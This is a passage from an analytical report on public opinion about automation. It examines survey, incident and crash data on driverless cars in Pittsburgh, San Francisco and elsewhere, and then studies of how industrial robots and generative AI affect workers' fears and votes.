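in every 100 newly exposed cyclists feel safe who otherwise would not have. The true effect could be larger, because a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona between the surveys, and 37% of respondents said this had worsened their opinion. It could also be zero. Members made up nearly half of the 2019 sample, whereas the members' own survey had supplied only 29% of the answers in 2017, and members were keener on the testing to begin with. Approval of Pittsburgh as a test site stayed at about 70%.

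The comments changed more clearly than the percentages did. In 2017 many people found the cars' cautious driving disorienting, and one asked, "how do i know if AI sees me?" By 2019 the usual word for an encounter was "unremarkable", which looks like habituation. Some cyclists admitted to testing how the cars would react to them. Others complained that the cars did not seem to account for the sharp turn cyclists have to make on Railroad Street to cross the tracks at a right angle.

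Respondents in both waves felt safer around self-driving cars than around human drivers. Eric Boerer, who ran the surveys, told TribLive that people elsewhere were warier because they had not yet encountered the cars. A likelier reason, which BikePGH also raises, is frustration with human drivers. Many respondents praised the cars for using turn signals and keeping to the speed limit. People who join a cycling group have probably had more bad encounters with drivers than most, which would make the cars compare well. There were also few self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, around 50 from five companies according to Das (2021) in *Autonomous vehicle safety*.

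Researchers can use the word "familiar" loosely. In a later analysis, *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bedekar (2025) reports that car owners who were extremely familiar with the technology rated the cars' safety at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 2.83 among those who were not familiar at all. The question was about knowledge of the technology, so a software engineer who had never seen one of the cars could have answered "extremely familiar". Bedekar credits the data to the city's transport department in 2021, but the breakdown covers 787 people and matches BikePGH's 2019 survey.

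### Blocked streets and fire engines

The Pittsburgh cars had a human inside to move them when they got stuck. San Francisco's driverless taxis did not, and the city's agencies began counting incidents. On 5 April 2022 a Cruise car stopped in a traffic lane and obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to a serious fire, according to *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023) by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's streets and buses. *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car 'Mayhem' in Letter to State* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that firefighters at another fire smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it.

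In a letter to the state regulator, SFMTA protested Cruise's request to expand. It said Cruise had permission to run 30 cars at night outside downtown and wanted to start with 100 across the whole city, then add more as it saw fit.

San Francisco agencies logged 92 incidents between 29 May and 31 December 2022, or about three a week (SFist, 2023). By 7 August 2023, the total since driverless service began was almost 600 (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). If both counts used the same definition, the rate had risen to as much as 16 a week. The city thought its count was only a fraction of the real number, because the companies did not disclose theirs.

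The rise in reports is evidence that the cars are a nuisance, but it is a poor measure of public opinion. According to SFMTA, the reports came from the public, city employees, news media and social media, so the count depends on both the number of cars and people's willingness to complain. Both probably went up in the months before the state's vote on expansion. Most of the early reports concerned Cruise, and Waymo's share grew later in 2023.

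Firefighters' reports are more telling because they come from people whose work the cars interrupted. The fire department had written about 55 by August 2023, most of them since that spring, according to Mission Local (2023). It first filed them as "Unusual Occurrence" reports, but by June it had renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson told the regulator, "I'm not trying to stop technology from moving forward", as Mission Local reported, and described the department's position as pro-safety. The department was asking for oversight because of its experience with the cars. Unlike the Phoenix airport manager who came to trust Waymo, and who met the cars in planned stages with a human aboard at first, San Francisco's firefighters met them at fires.

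Other problems affect very few people. In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars parked overnight in a lot south of San Francisco's downtown honked at one another as they maneuvered, waking people in the surrounding apartments. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk at vehicles reversing towards them, and it changed the software. Cyclists have a more lasting complaint about cars that stop in bike lanes and force them into traffic. The nearest official measure is the number of parking tickets the city gave Waymo, 589 in 2024, but that figure covers every kind of illegal stop.

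If 500 people lived around that parking lot and all of them turned against the cars, opposition in a city of about 800,000 would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a poll to detect. So support in San Francisco could climb by 23 points while some residents had good reason to be angrier than before.

The problem takes new forms as the cars enter new cities. On 20 September 2026, less than three weeks after Waymo opened in Denver, one of its cars drove through a farmers' market while vendors were setting up. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market*, the organizers said the car went around the barricades, while a local broadcaster reported that someone had moved them for the vendors and that the car followed a vendor's vehicle in. Nobody was hurt.

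### Attacks on the cars

A few people have gone beyond complaining. Motives differ a great deal from case to case, and often nobody knows them.

In Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo tested its vans, police recorded about 20 incidents in the two years to late 2018. People slashed tires and threw rocks, and one man pointed a revolver at the human backup driver. He told police he hated the cars and mentioned the pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car. Another resident repeatedly tried to force the vans off the road, and his wife said one had nearly hit their son. Chandler is the clearest case of negative contact leading to hostility, although the anger of the man with the revolver came at least partly from the news.

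In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel ran a political campaign against driverless taxis. It had found that a traffic cone on the hood made a taxi stop until somebody removed it, and it encouraged others to try this in the weeks before the state's vote. The group's complaint that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles was about exposure to them. But it also wanted better public transport instead of more cars, and good driving would not have changed that view.

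The two best-known fires had less to do with driverless cars. On 10 February 2024, a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car, and somebody threw a firework inside. No group gave a reason. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Some protesters distrusted the cars' cameras, but the raids had brought people onto the street. An empty car is also an easy target because it can't drive off through a crowd and has no driver to hurt.

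One man in Denver seems to be responsible for about 30 attacks on Waymo robotaxis since September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. He boxes the cars in with his Toyota and traffic cones and throws eggs at them. The Toyota belongs to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, so he may be angry about competition, but police have not identified him. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, treats this motive as a possibility, and the evidence supports no more than that. Prosecutors saw no crime because they saw no damage, but they were still looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo had reported only seven of the attacks to police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

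The number of attacks in Denver is a poor measure of public opinion there because it reflects one man's persistence. Attacks were also a poor guide to opinion in San Francisco. Between the cone campaign and the summer of 2025, people there burned a car in front of a crowd, yet strong opposition among voters fell by more than half.

However, a rise in attacks could be an early warning of growing public hostility. Attackers come from the extreme end of public opinion, and a small shift in the average can greatly change the size of that extreme. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only people more than 4 standard deviations above the average would attack a car. That is about 32 people in a million. If average hostility rises by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a poll by 8 points, the number becomes about 72.

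Attacks would double if the fleet doubled, even if nobody's opinion changed. Waymo's cars now cover about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf, so there are far more of them to attack than there were in Chandler. Attacks per million miles would be a fairer measure. It would also help to count separate attackers, since one man could be responsible for thirty eggings.

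## How crashes, failures and news reports move opinion

Counting per mile matters even more for crashes than for attacks, because a growing fleet can have more crashes every year while driving more safely. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but crashes per mile fell and most were minor, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). Residents need the crash rate to judge the cars, but news reports mostly cover single crashes. Only 5 to 7% of American adults have ridden in a driverless car, so most of the country knows the cars mainly from those reports.

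### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with the number average human drivers would have had in the same places. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, makes a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024. It is unrelated to the Los Angeles survey of the same name.

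| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Teoh and colleagues: serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 64 | about 203 |
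| Teoh and colleagues: non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 14 | about 75 |

Waymo starts its human benchmark with police records of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates. Those records leave out about a third of injury crashes because drivers don't report them, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. It has an interest in the result, but its staff published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

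Teoh and colleagues used the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. They read the reports one by one, because until 2025 companies had to report even bumps too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. The 1,692 records covered 977 incidents. The researchers dropped about a quarter of these, for example because a human was driving or the car had merely run over debris, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about 159 of them, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. The resulting crash rate for driverless Waymos was 68% below the human rate, with a margin of error from about 60% to 75%.

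Both comparisons show the cars crashing less than human drivers, but by different amounts. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give 76%. The human benchmarks differ much more, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of this difference. Most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including suburbs. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the lower human benchmark would cut the reduction to 47%. That still favors the cars, even though it understates the reduction by counting minor Waymo injuries that nobody would report to the police.

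Some important things are missing from both comparisons:

- **Freeways.** Both cover ordinary streets only.
- **Deaths.** At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to analyze deaths separately.
- **Obstruction.** A car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything does not count as a crash.
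- **Empty cars.** Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, so there were fewer people to injure.
- **Better human drivers.** The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat.

Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, are also lower for Waymo. Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony* that a study with the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

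No similar comparison exists for Waymo's rivals, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Noah Washington, writing in Torque News, counted 697 incident reports from Waymo in the federal data and 18 from Tesla, which had blacked out every description of what happened. Without the miles each company drove, this roughly 39-fold difference doesn't show which is safer.

Waymo's cars still crash often enough to keep bad news coming. At about 4 million miles a week, a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles means two or three a week. Human drivers would have had about 15 over the same distance, but the dozen crashes avoided don't make the news.

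### The death in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human backup driver at the wheel. Uber suspended testing. The Truth About Cars' *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (2018) describes a later report that the sensors had detected Herzberg but the software had dismissed the signal as a false alarm.

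In early 2017, 78% of drivers polled by AAA, the American motoring organization, said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. By December, the figure had fallen to 63%. In April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, it was 73%, according to Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. The rise reversed two-thirds of the previous year's decline. AAA also found that 63% would feel less safe walking or cycling near such cars.

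This is the best before-and-after evidence for any single event, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Herzberg's death. Later that month a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, crashed in California and killed its driver. Many people don't distinguish between the two technologies, so the Tesla crash may have caused some of the 10-point rise. Hardly any of the drivers AAA polled could have encountered a self-driving car, so the rise was an effect of indirect exposure.

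An earlier death in a Tesla had much less effect on opinion. The consulting firm AlixPartners polled Americans before and after the news in June 2016 that a driver using Autopilot had died. Interest in self-driving cars fell by about 3 points, while awareness of them rose by about 10, according to Fortune (2016). Perhaps people react more strongly when the victim, like Herzberg, had not chosen to use the technology. But AlixPartners asked about interest and AAA asked about fear, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

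### The Cruise crash and its concealment

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

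Nobody seems to have polled the public just before and just after the Cruise crash. GrowSF's first San Francisco poll came a few weeks before it, but the next came 22 months later, when support had risen by 23 points and Cruise had left. The two polls would have missed any temporary drop in between. JD Power's national confidence index rose from 37 in 2023 to 39 in 2024, so it shows no lasting damage either.

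Without those polls, we also can't tell whether the crash or the concealment did more harm. A human driver caused the first impact, so the public might have seen Cruise as unlucky as well as at fault if the company had been honest. Researchers could still test this by describing the crash to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one that the company hid the dragging. The difference between the groups' opinions would show how much of the damage operators can avoid by being open.

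### A power cut, a child and several recalls

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled more than 1,500 Waymo cars. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and the cars waited. Human drivers also struggle at dead traffic lights, but this kind of failure is typical of a fleet, whose cars rely on the same remote staff.

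No pollster ran the same poll before and after the power cut. The Chronicle's poll five months later found about the same balance of favorable and unfavorable views as GrowSF's July 2025 poll. This is weak evidence against a large, lasting drop in favorable views, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Waymo reported the crash to the regulator the same day. The company said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

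Waymo's figures show how well the car braked. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been going more slowly, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked cars around it. A parent could accept all of Waymo's figures and still think the car was driving too fast. Twelve days after the crash, Peña testified to the Senate about Waymo's record with pedestrians and did not mention the child in the written testimony. No pollster seems to have measured the effect of this crash on public opinion.

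Waymo also recalled nearly 3,800 cars in 2026 after one drove into floodwater. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 in June because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Because the cars share software, one fault puts almost the whole fleet under recall. A reader may imagine that all 4,000 cars had done something dangerous, when only a few had.

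The construction problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. California called this an "imminent hazard" and barred the company from freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Its published crash rates leave out freeways, so they can't show whether the cars are safe there.

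News reports can also link a driverless car to a death that began with a human driver. In August 2026 a car hit a man in Dallas and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) gives that order of events in its headline, but the title of the accompanying video describes him as struck by a car "and driverless Waymo." Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who saw only the video's title would probably blame the Waymo more. Again, no poll shows whether people did.

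### National opinion through all of this

The national polls are too infrequent to detect the effect of any one event, but they show whether opinion was lower after several events.

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Tempe, March 2018 | 63% afraid to ride (AAA, December 2017) | 73% (AAA, April 2018) |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Confidence index of 37 (JD Power, 2023) | 39 (JD Power, 2024) |
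| Power cut and Santa Monica, winter 2025–26 | 25% enthusiastic (YouGov, September 2025) | 32% (YouGov, May 2026) |
| June recall and November freeway ban, 2026 | No matching poll | No matching poll |

JD Power surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026, after the power cut and the Santa Monica crash but before the June recall. Its confidence index was still 39, although the share of owners who could correctly identify full automation had risen from 43% in 2024 to 58%.

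Bryan Reimer, an automation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked with JD Power, told Fortune that people accept technology more readily when they understand its limitations. The flat index does not necessarily contradict this, because JD Power tested whether people could recognize full automation, not whether they knew what the cars do badly. Better understanding may also have raised confidence while bad news lowered it by the same amount.

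Trust in a self-driving car depends heavily on who or what it is carrying. JD Power found that 54% of respondents had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. A crash that involves a child may therefore reduce trust more than one that damages a parked car, although nobody has tested this.

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of the company got worse during the year, while more of them would consider using it. The two trends can come from different people. Someone in a city where Waymo has just launched may start to consider using it, while someone elsewhere who only reads about recalls may think less of the company. One person can also think less of Waymo and still consider using it, as people do with airlines they dislike.

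### Do bad events outweigh good ones?

Crashes, failures and news reports almost certainly move opinion in the short run. In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars took most of a year to fall 15 points and only four months to rise 10 points. Good driving seems to have had much less effect. Waymo added more than 200 million driverless miles between the end of 2024 and June 2026, with few serious crashes, while JD Power's index stayed flat.

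News can also spread faster than opinion changes. After a fatal Tesla crash made headlines in April 2021, the company's YouGov "Buzz" score fell from 9.8 to −2.6 in just over a week. But Buzz measures whether people have heard good or bad things about a brand, so the fall mostly shows that they had noticed the story, not that they trusted the cars less.

One 2021 poll suggests that news of crashes might not lower trust in self-driving cars. Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted the cars, told them about Tesla's crashes and the federal investigation, and asked again. An Ohio State University student page, *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*, reports that the share who trusted the cars rose by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. This is a weak test, because many people had already heard the news, and people like to give consistent answers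 a few minutes apart. Still, if bad news always greatly reduced trust, the poll should have shown some drop.

There is less evidence that the harm lasts. In *YouTube AV 50K* (2018), a collection of YouTube comments on self-driving cars, average sentiment peaked in February 2018, dropped sharply in March and rose again within a few months. People who comment on videos aren't typical, though, and angry commenters may have moved on to other videos. Fear fell more slowly in AAA's polls. In early 2019, 71% of drivers were still afraid, barely fewer than just after Herzberg's death, and in early 2025 about 60% were.

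Damage that fades can still hold opinion down if bad events are frequent. Suppose that a crash makes 10% more of the public afraid and that half of any such effect disappears every six months. A year after a single crash, only 2.5 points are left. If there is a similar crash every year, the leftovers add up, and just before each new one the public is still

2.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 + … ≈ 3.3 points

more afraid than it would have been, and 13.3 points just after it. Those numbers are invented, but the pattern would fit a national index that hasn't moved while the cars' record kept improving. It would also mean that opinion depends on the number of newsworthy failures rather than on the rate per mile, which is bad news for a company that is growing quickly.

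However, the index could have stalled without any such cause. Most Americans still live nowhere near a driverless taxi and may have no reason to change their minds. Support in San Francisco rose over a period that included the Cruise crash, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one terrible event lowers support for years, though Cruise's exit probably helped.

### Does first-hand experience protect opinion?

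Companies often hope that people who know self-driving cars will be less affected by bad news about them, and Pittsburgh offers the closest thing to a test. Uber had been driving its cars there for 18 months when one of the company's cars killed Herzberg in Arizona. Yet in BikePGH's surveys, about the same share of respondents felt safe sharing the road with the cars in 2019 as in 2017. Nationally, fear was still high in early 2019.

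Pittsburgh's respondents also seem to have soured on Uber more than on the technology, according to TribLive, and 72% still thought self-driving cars would make roads safer, while 15% thought they would make roads less safe. That fits the claim quite well, because people who have encountered cars from several companies can tell the companies apart.

But 37% of the same respondents said Herzberg's death had worsened their opinion, so the protection was far from complete. The second BikePGH survey also had a larger share of cycling-group members, which could be hiding a fall in opinion among everyone else. The published results don't show whether respondents who had encountered the cars reacted less to the death than those who hadn't.

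Waymo's ridership gives the claim only limited support, because the company was expanding. It gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Peña, and more than half a million by November, after the recalls and during the freeway ban. Riders clearly did not leave en masse, but Waymo went from six metropolitan areas to 15 in that time, so growth in new cities could have offset losses in the old ones.

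Good experience may also protect trust less than companies hope. The invented resident began with a 10% suspicion of a hidden software fault, and a hundred trouble-free wet nights would lower it to about 4%. If one of the cars then blocked the junction in the rain, the suspicion would jump to about 80%, compared with 92% for somebody without those hundred nights. A rare failure would therefore nearly cancel the effect of the good experience. A passenger learns even less about how the car will handle floodwater from dry-weather rides in Phoenix.

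If riders do stay calmer than this, it may be because they like the service, already believe that news reports exaggerate, or do not want to admit that they chose something dangerous, rather than because of evidence. They were also more enthusiastic than other people before their first ride, so they might have stayed calm about the news even if they had never ridden.

Living among driverless taxis can make their failures more damaging to public opinion. The December power cut, which most Americans knew only from a short news item, left San Franciscans with blocked streets on their way home. The people with the most good experience of the taxis therefore also had the most direct experience of the failure. Some residents had begun to sour on the cars by the following summer, after dozens got stuck on the night of the fireworks. Familiarity may limit the effect of news about a crash in another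 state, but not the effect of a failure people experience themselves.

A proper test would question the same riders and non-riders, in the same cities, shortly before and after a widely reported failure. A monthly survey of the same panel could do this without predicting when failures would happen, because newsworthy ones occurred every couple of months in 2026. The analysis would need to account for the groups' different starting points, since only about 21% of non-riders were comfortable riding alone, compared with 72% of riders. A 5-point fall would be nearly a quarter of the comfortable non-riders, but only about 7% of the comfortable riders.

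## When the system arrives at work

Employees often can't refuse the AI systems their employers install, whereas a passenger who loses faith in driverless taxis can take the bus. The systems may frustrate employees and also cost them their pay. Employees are also better judges than most passengers, because they know the job and can see how well the machine does it.

An AI system can reach workers as a tool they control or as a machine that takes over their tasks. An accountant who has a chatbot draft a letter still decides whether to send it, but a welder has no such choice when a car plant puts a robot on the line. The same technology can do both. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares 26,104 European workers who use computers. Those who used generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, were 12.9 percentage points more likely to say they had lost tasks to technology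 than similar non-users in the same occupation and industry. They were also 10.1 points more likely to say they had gained new tasks. A job title is therefore a poor guide to which kind of exposure a worker gets.

### Industrial robots and votes

Industrial robots are the clearest case of a machine taking over tasks, and economists and political scientists have looked for the resulting hostility in election results. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They had no record of which voters worked near robots, so they estimated each region's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots spread.

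To do this, they took the number of new robots per 1,000 workers that each industry had installed across the country. They multiplied it by the share of the region's workers in that industry and added up the results. Here is an invented country with two regions:

| Industry | New robots per 1,000 workers, nationwide, over two years | Share of workers in region A | Share of workers in region B |
|---|---|---|---|
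| Cars | 2 | 15% | 3% |
| Food | 0.5 | 4% | 8% |
| Everything else | 0 | 81% | 89% |

Region A scores (0.15 × 2) + (0.04 × 0.5) = 0.32 new robots per 1,000 workers.

Region B scores (0.03 × 2) + (0.08 × 0.5) = 0.10.

The gap of 0.22 is about one standard deviation in the real data. Anelli and colleagues estimate that a gap this size added 1.8 percentage points to the vote for radical-right parties, which is a large effect because these parties averaged 5.7%.

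Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be happier with mainstream parties, and this could hide some of the effect. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each country's robot purchases from purchases by the same industries in other countries. Without this correction, the estimate falls from 1.8 points to about 0.8.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, used a similar score of how much robots had affected each county to study the 2016 US presidential election. Between 2012 and 2016, the Republican share of the vote rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of this score than in one at the 25th. The difference shrinks to about 0.4 points when they adjust for other local conditions and compare only counties in the same state. When they also predict robot use from each area's industries in 1980, it is about 0.9 points.

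The 0.9 estimate implies that if robot use had barely grown before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, but her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 points. With the 0.4 estimate, only Michigan would have changed hands and Donald Trump would still have won. The evidence that robots helped Trump somewhat is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

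A common objection to both studies is that places with many robots differ in other ways, and may already have leaned towards nationalist parties or suffered more from foreign competition. Frey and colleagues still find the effect after adjusting for Chinese imports. Anelli and colleagues also gave individuals higher scores if their age, sex, education and region would have led them into easily automated jobs in the early 1990s. A score one standard deviation higher made a radical-right vote 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points more likely, depending on how they rated the jobs. The result hardly changed when they compared people within the same region. In a later paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), it also held after they adjusted for hostility to immigrants and cultural traditionalism.

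A bigger problem for the question of exposure is that hardly any of this evidence is about first-hand contact. A hairdresser gets the same score as a welder in the same region. When the researchers dropped everyone in the car industry, which uses the most robots, their estimate for individuals stayed almost the same, so people who work beside robots can't be producing the result. It seems to come from people whose job prospects have worsened, many of whom may never have seen an industrial robot.

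Votes are also a poor measure of how people feel about machines. Trump barely mentioned technology during the campaign, and radical-right parties mostly talk about immigration and national identity. Anelli and colleagues point to evidence that people want protection from foreign trade even when they lost their jobs to technology. According to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, the researchers call automation one cause among many. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions helps explain why the reaction took a right-wing form.

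Polls show hostility to automation more directly. In a 2017 Pew survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58% of American adults wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. So people can object strongly to automation and still base their votes on other issues.

### Are AI users calmer than non-users?

In American surveys, workers who use generative AI worry more about it than workers who don't, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity calmed people. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25%, compared with 18% among non-users.

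Occupation could explain that gap, since programmers both use AI more and have more reason to fear it. So the researchers looked only at users and compared people in the same broad occupational group, adjusting for age, sex, race and education. Someone who used AI for ten more hours a week put their risk 3.2 points higher. Greater use therefore goes with greater fear even within occupational groups, though the groups are broad enough to include very different computer jobs.

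The tasks people gave to AI also mattered:

| Task done with AI | Share of more fearful users | Share of less fearful users |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from experience whether AI can replace them. Someone who uses AI to help with a memo sees a faster way to do a chore, while a programmer who watches AI write working code sees it do a programmer's job. This is plausible, but programmers have also read more than most people about AI replacing programmers.

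The researchers found no clear sign that the fears had come true. In the occupations most open to AI, layoffs had not risen measurably more than in other occupations by late 2025, and job advertisements had not fallen measurably more by early 2025. But one alternative measure showed a large drop in advertisements. The data also end before most of the two years that workers were asked to predict, so their fears may still come true.

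Each round also questioned new people, so the study can't show whether anybody became more afraid after starting to use AI. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) comes closer because it uses repeated Gallup surveys of the same American workers between 2023 and 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were 3 to 12.9 percentage points more likely than others to expect technology to eliminate their job within five years, depending on what Makridis adjusted for.

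Events that affect both AI use and fear could still explain part of the gap. For example, a company might frighten its staff by announcing a restructuring and tell them to use more AI in the same month.

The fear also affects how workers feel about their jobs. Makridis reports in Gallup's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that when workers came to think their job was at risk, their engagement with work fell by 0.20 standard deviations and their burnout rose by 0.18. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job.

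Whether people use AI may matter less than what they get out of it. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the share of American workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Economists at the bank asked people who had come across AI at work whether it made them feel more productive. About 6% of those who strongly agreed were worried about their jobs, as were about 6% of those who strongly disagreed, compared with 21% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed.

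The economists' explanation is that the first group hardly used AI for their tasks, the second had benefited from it, and the people in the middle had handed over work to it without gaining much. This fits the difference between AI that workers use as a tool and AI that takes over their work quite well. But only 6% of the workers in the analysis strongly agreed, probably fewer than 80 people, so their low level of worry could be partly due to chance.

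### What happens when chance decides who uses AI

An experiment in Britain had more encouraging results. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age adults three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

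The ChatGPT group was no more likely to fear losing a job to technology. They were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to want the government to restrict it. But their support for social programs rose, and they placed themselves further to the left politically. The researchers suggest that people who found the tool useful for themselves began to worry about what it would do to others.

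Random assignment makes this experiment the strongest evidence that using AI can itself improve opinions of it. But the median session lasted 28 minutes, and every participant already had a ChatGPT account. No employers were watching, and nobody lost a job as a result of the improved email. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* cautions that workers may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely.

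The British and American results can both be right. A short session gives people a good reason to like the tool, while months at work give them time to think about what their employer might do with it. The two studies also measured different things. Someone can think AI is good for society, want fewer limits on it and still expect to lose their job, though the people in the British experiment didn't expect to lose theirs.

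*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) used a 2023 national survey of 5,742 employees in Finland and found no consistent link between AI use and job satisfaction, though people who worked with AI themselves were more enthusiastic about their work. Fear of being replaced by technology was about the same as in 2018. Official records showed that people who feared being replaced were no more likely to change occupation, go back to studying or lose their jobs afterwards.

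Bryson and colleagues think Finland's high trust and generous safety net may have reduced the effects of AI on workers. It is at least as likely that AI had not yet affected them much. Only 9% of employees used AI themselves in 2023, and 99 people in the survey said it was definitely essential to their work. The survey also moved from face to face in 2018 to online in 2023, which could have hidden a small change in fear.

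### Occupations under direct pressure

Robots mostly threatened factory workers, but fear of AI is now more common among office workers. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

Film and television workers in Los Angeles are especially worried about AI. The USC Schaeffer Center found that 59% of the county's entertainment workers expected AI to eliminate more jobs like theirs than it creates, compared with 36% of other workers. On average, entertainment workers put their own risk of losing a job to AI within five years at 30%, while other workers put theirs at 21%. The gap in personal risk is much smaller, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine their industry declining than losing their own job.

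AI is only one of the industry's problems. In the past year, 31% of entertainment workers had seen their income rise, compared with 39% of others, and 52% were dissatisfied with their finances, compared with 30% of others. People who are already short of work may expect the worst from any new technology. The survey didn't separate workers who had used AI from those who had only heard that studios might use it, so it can't show how much of the fear comes from first-hand exposure.

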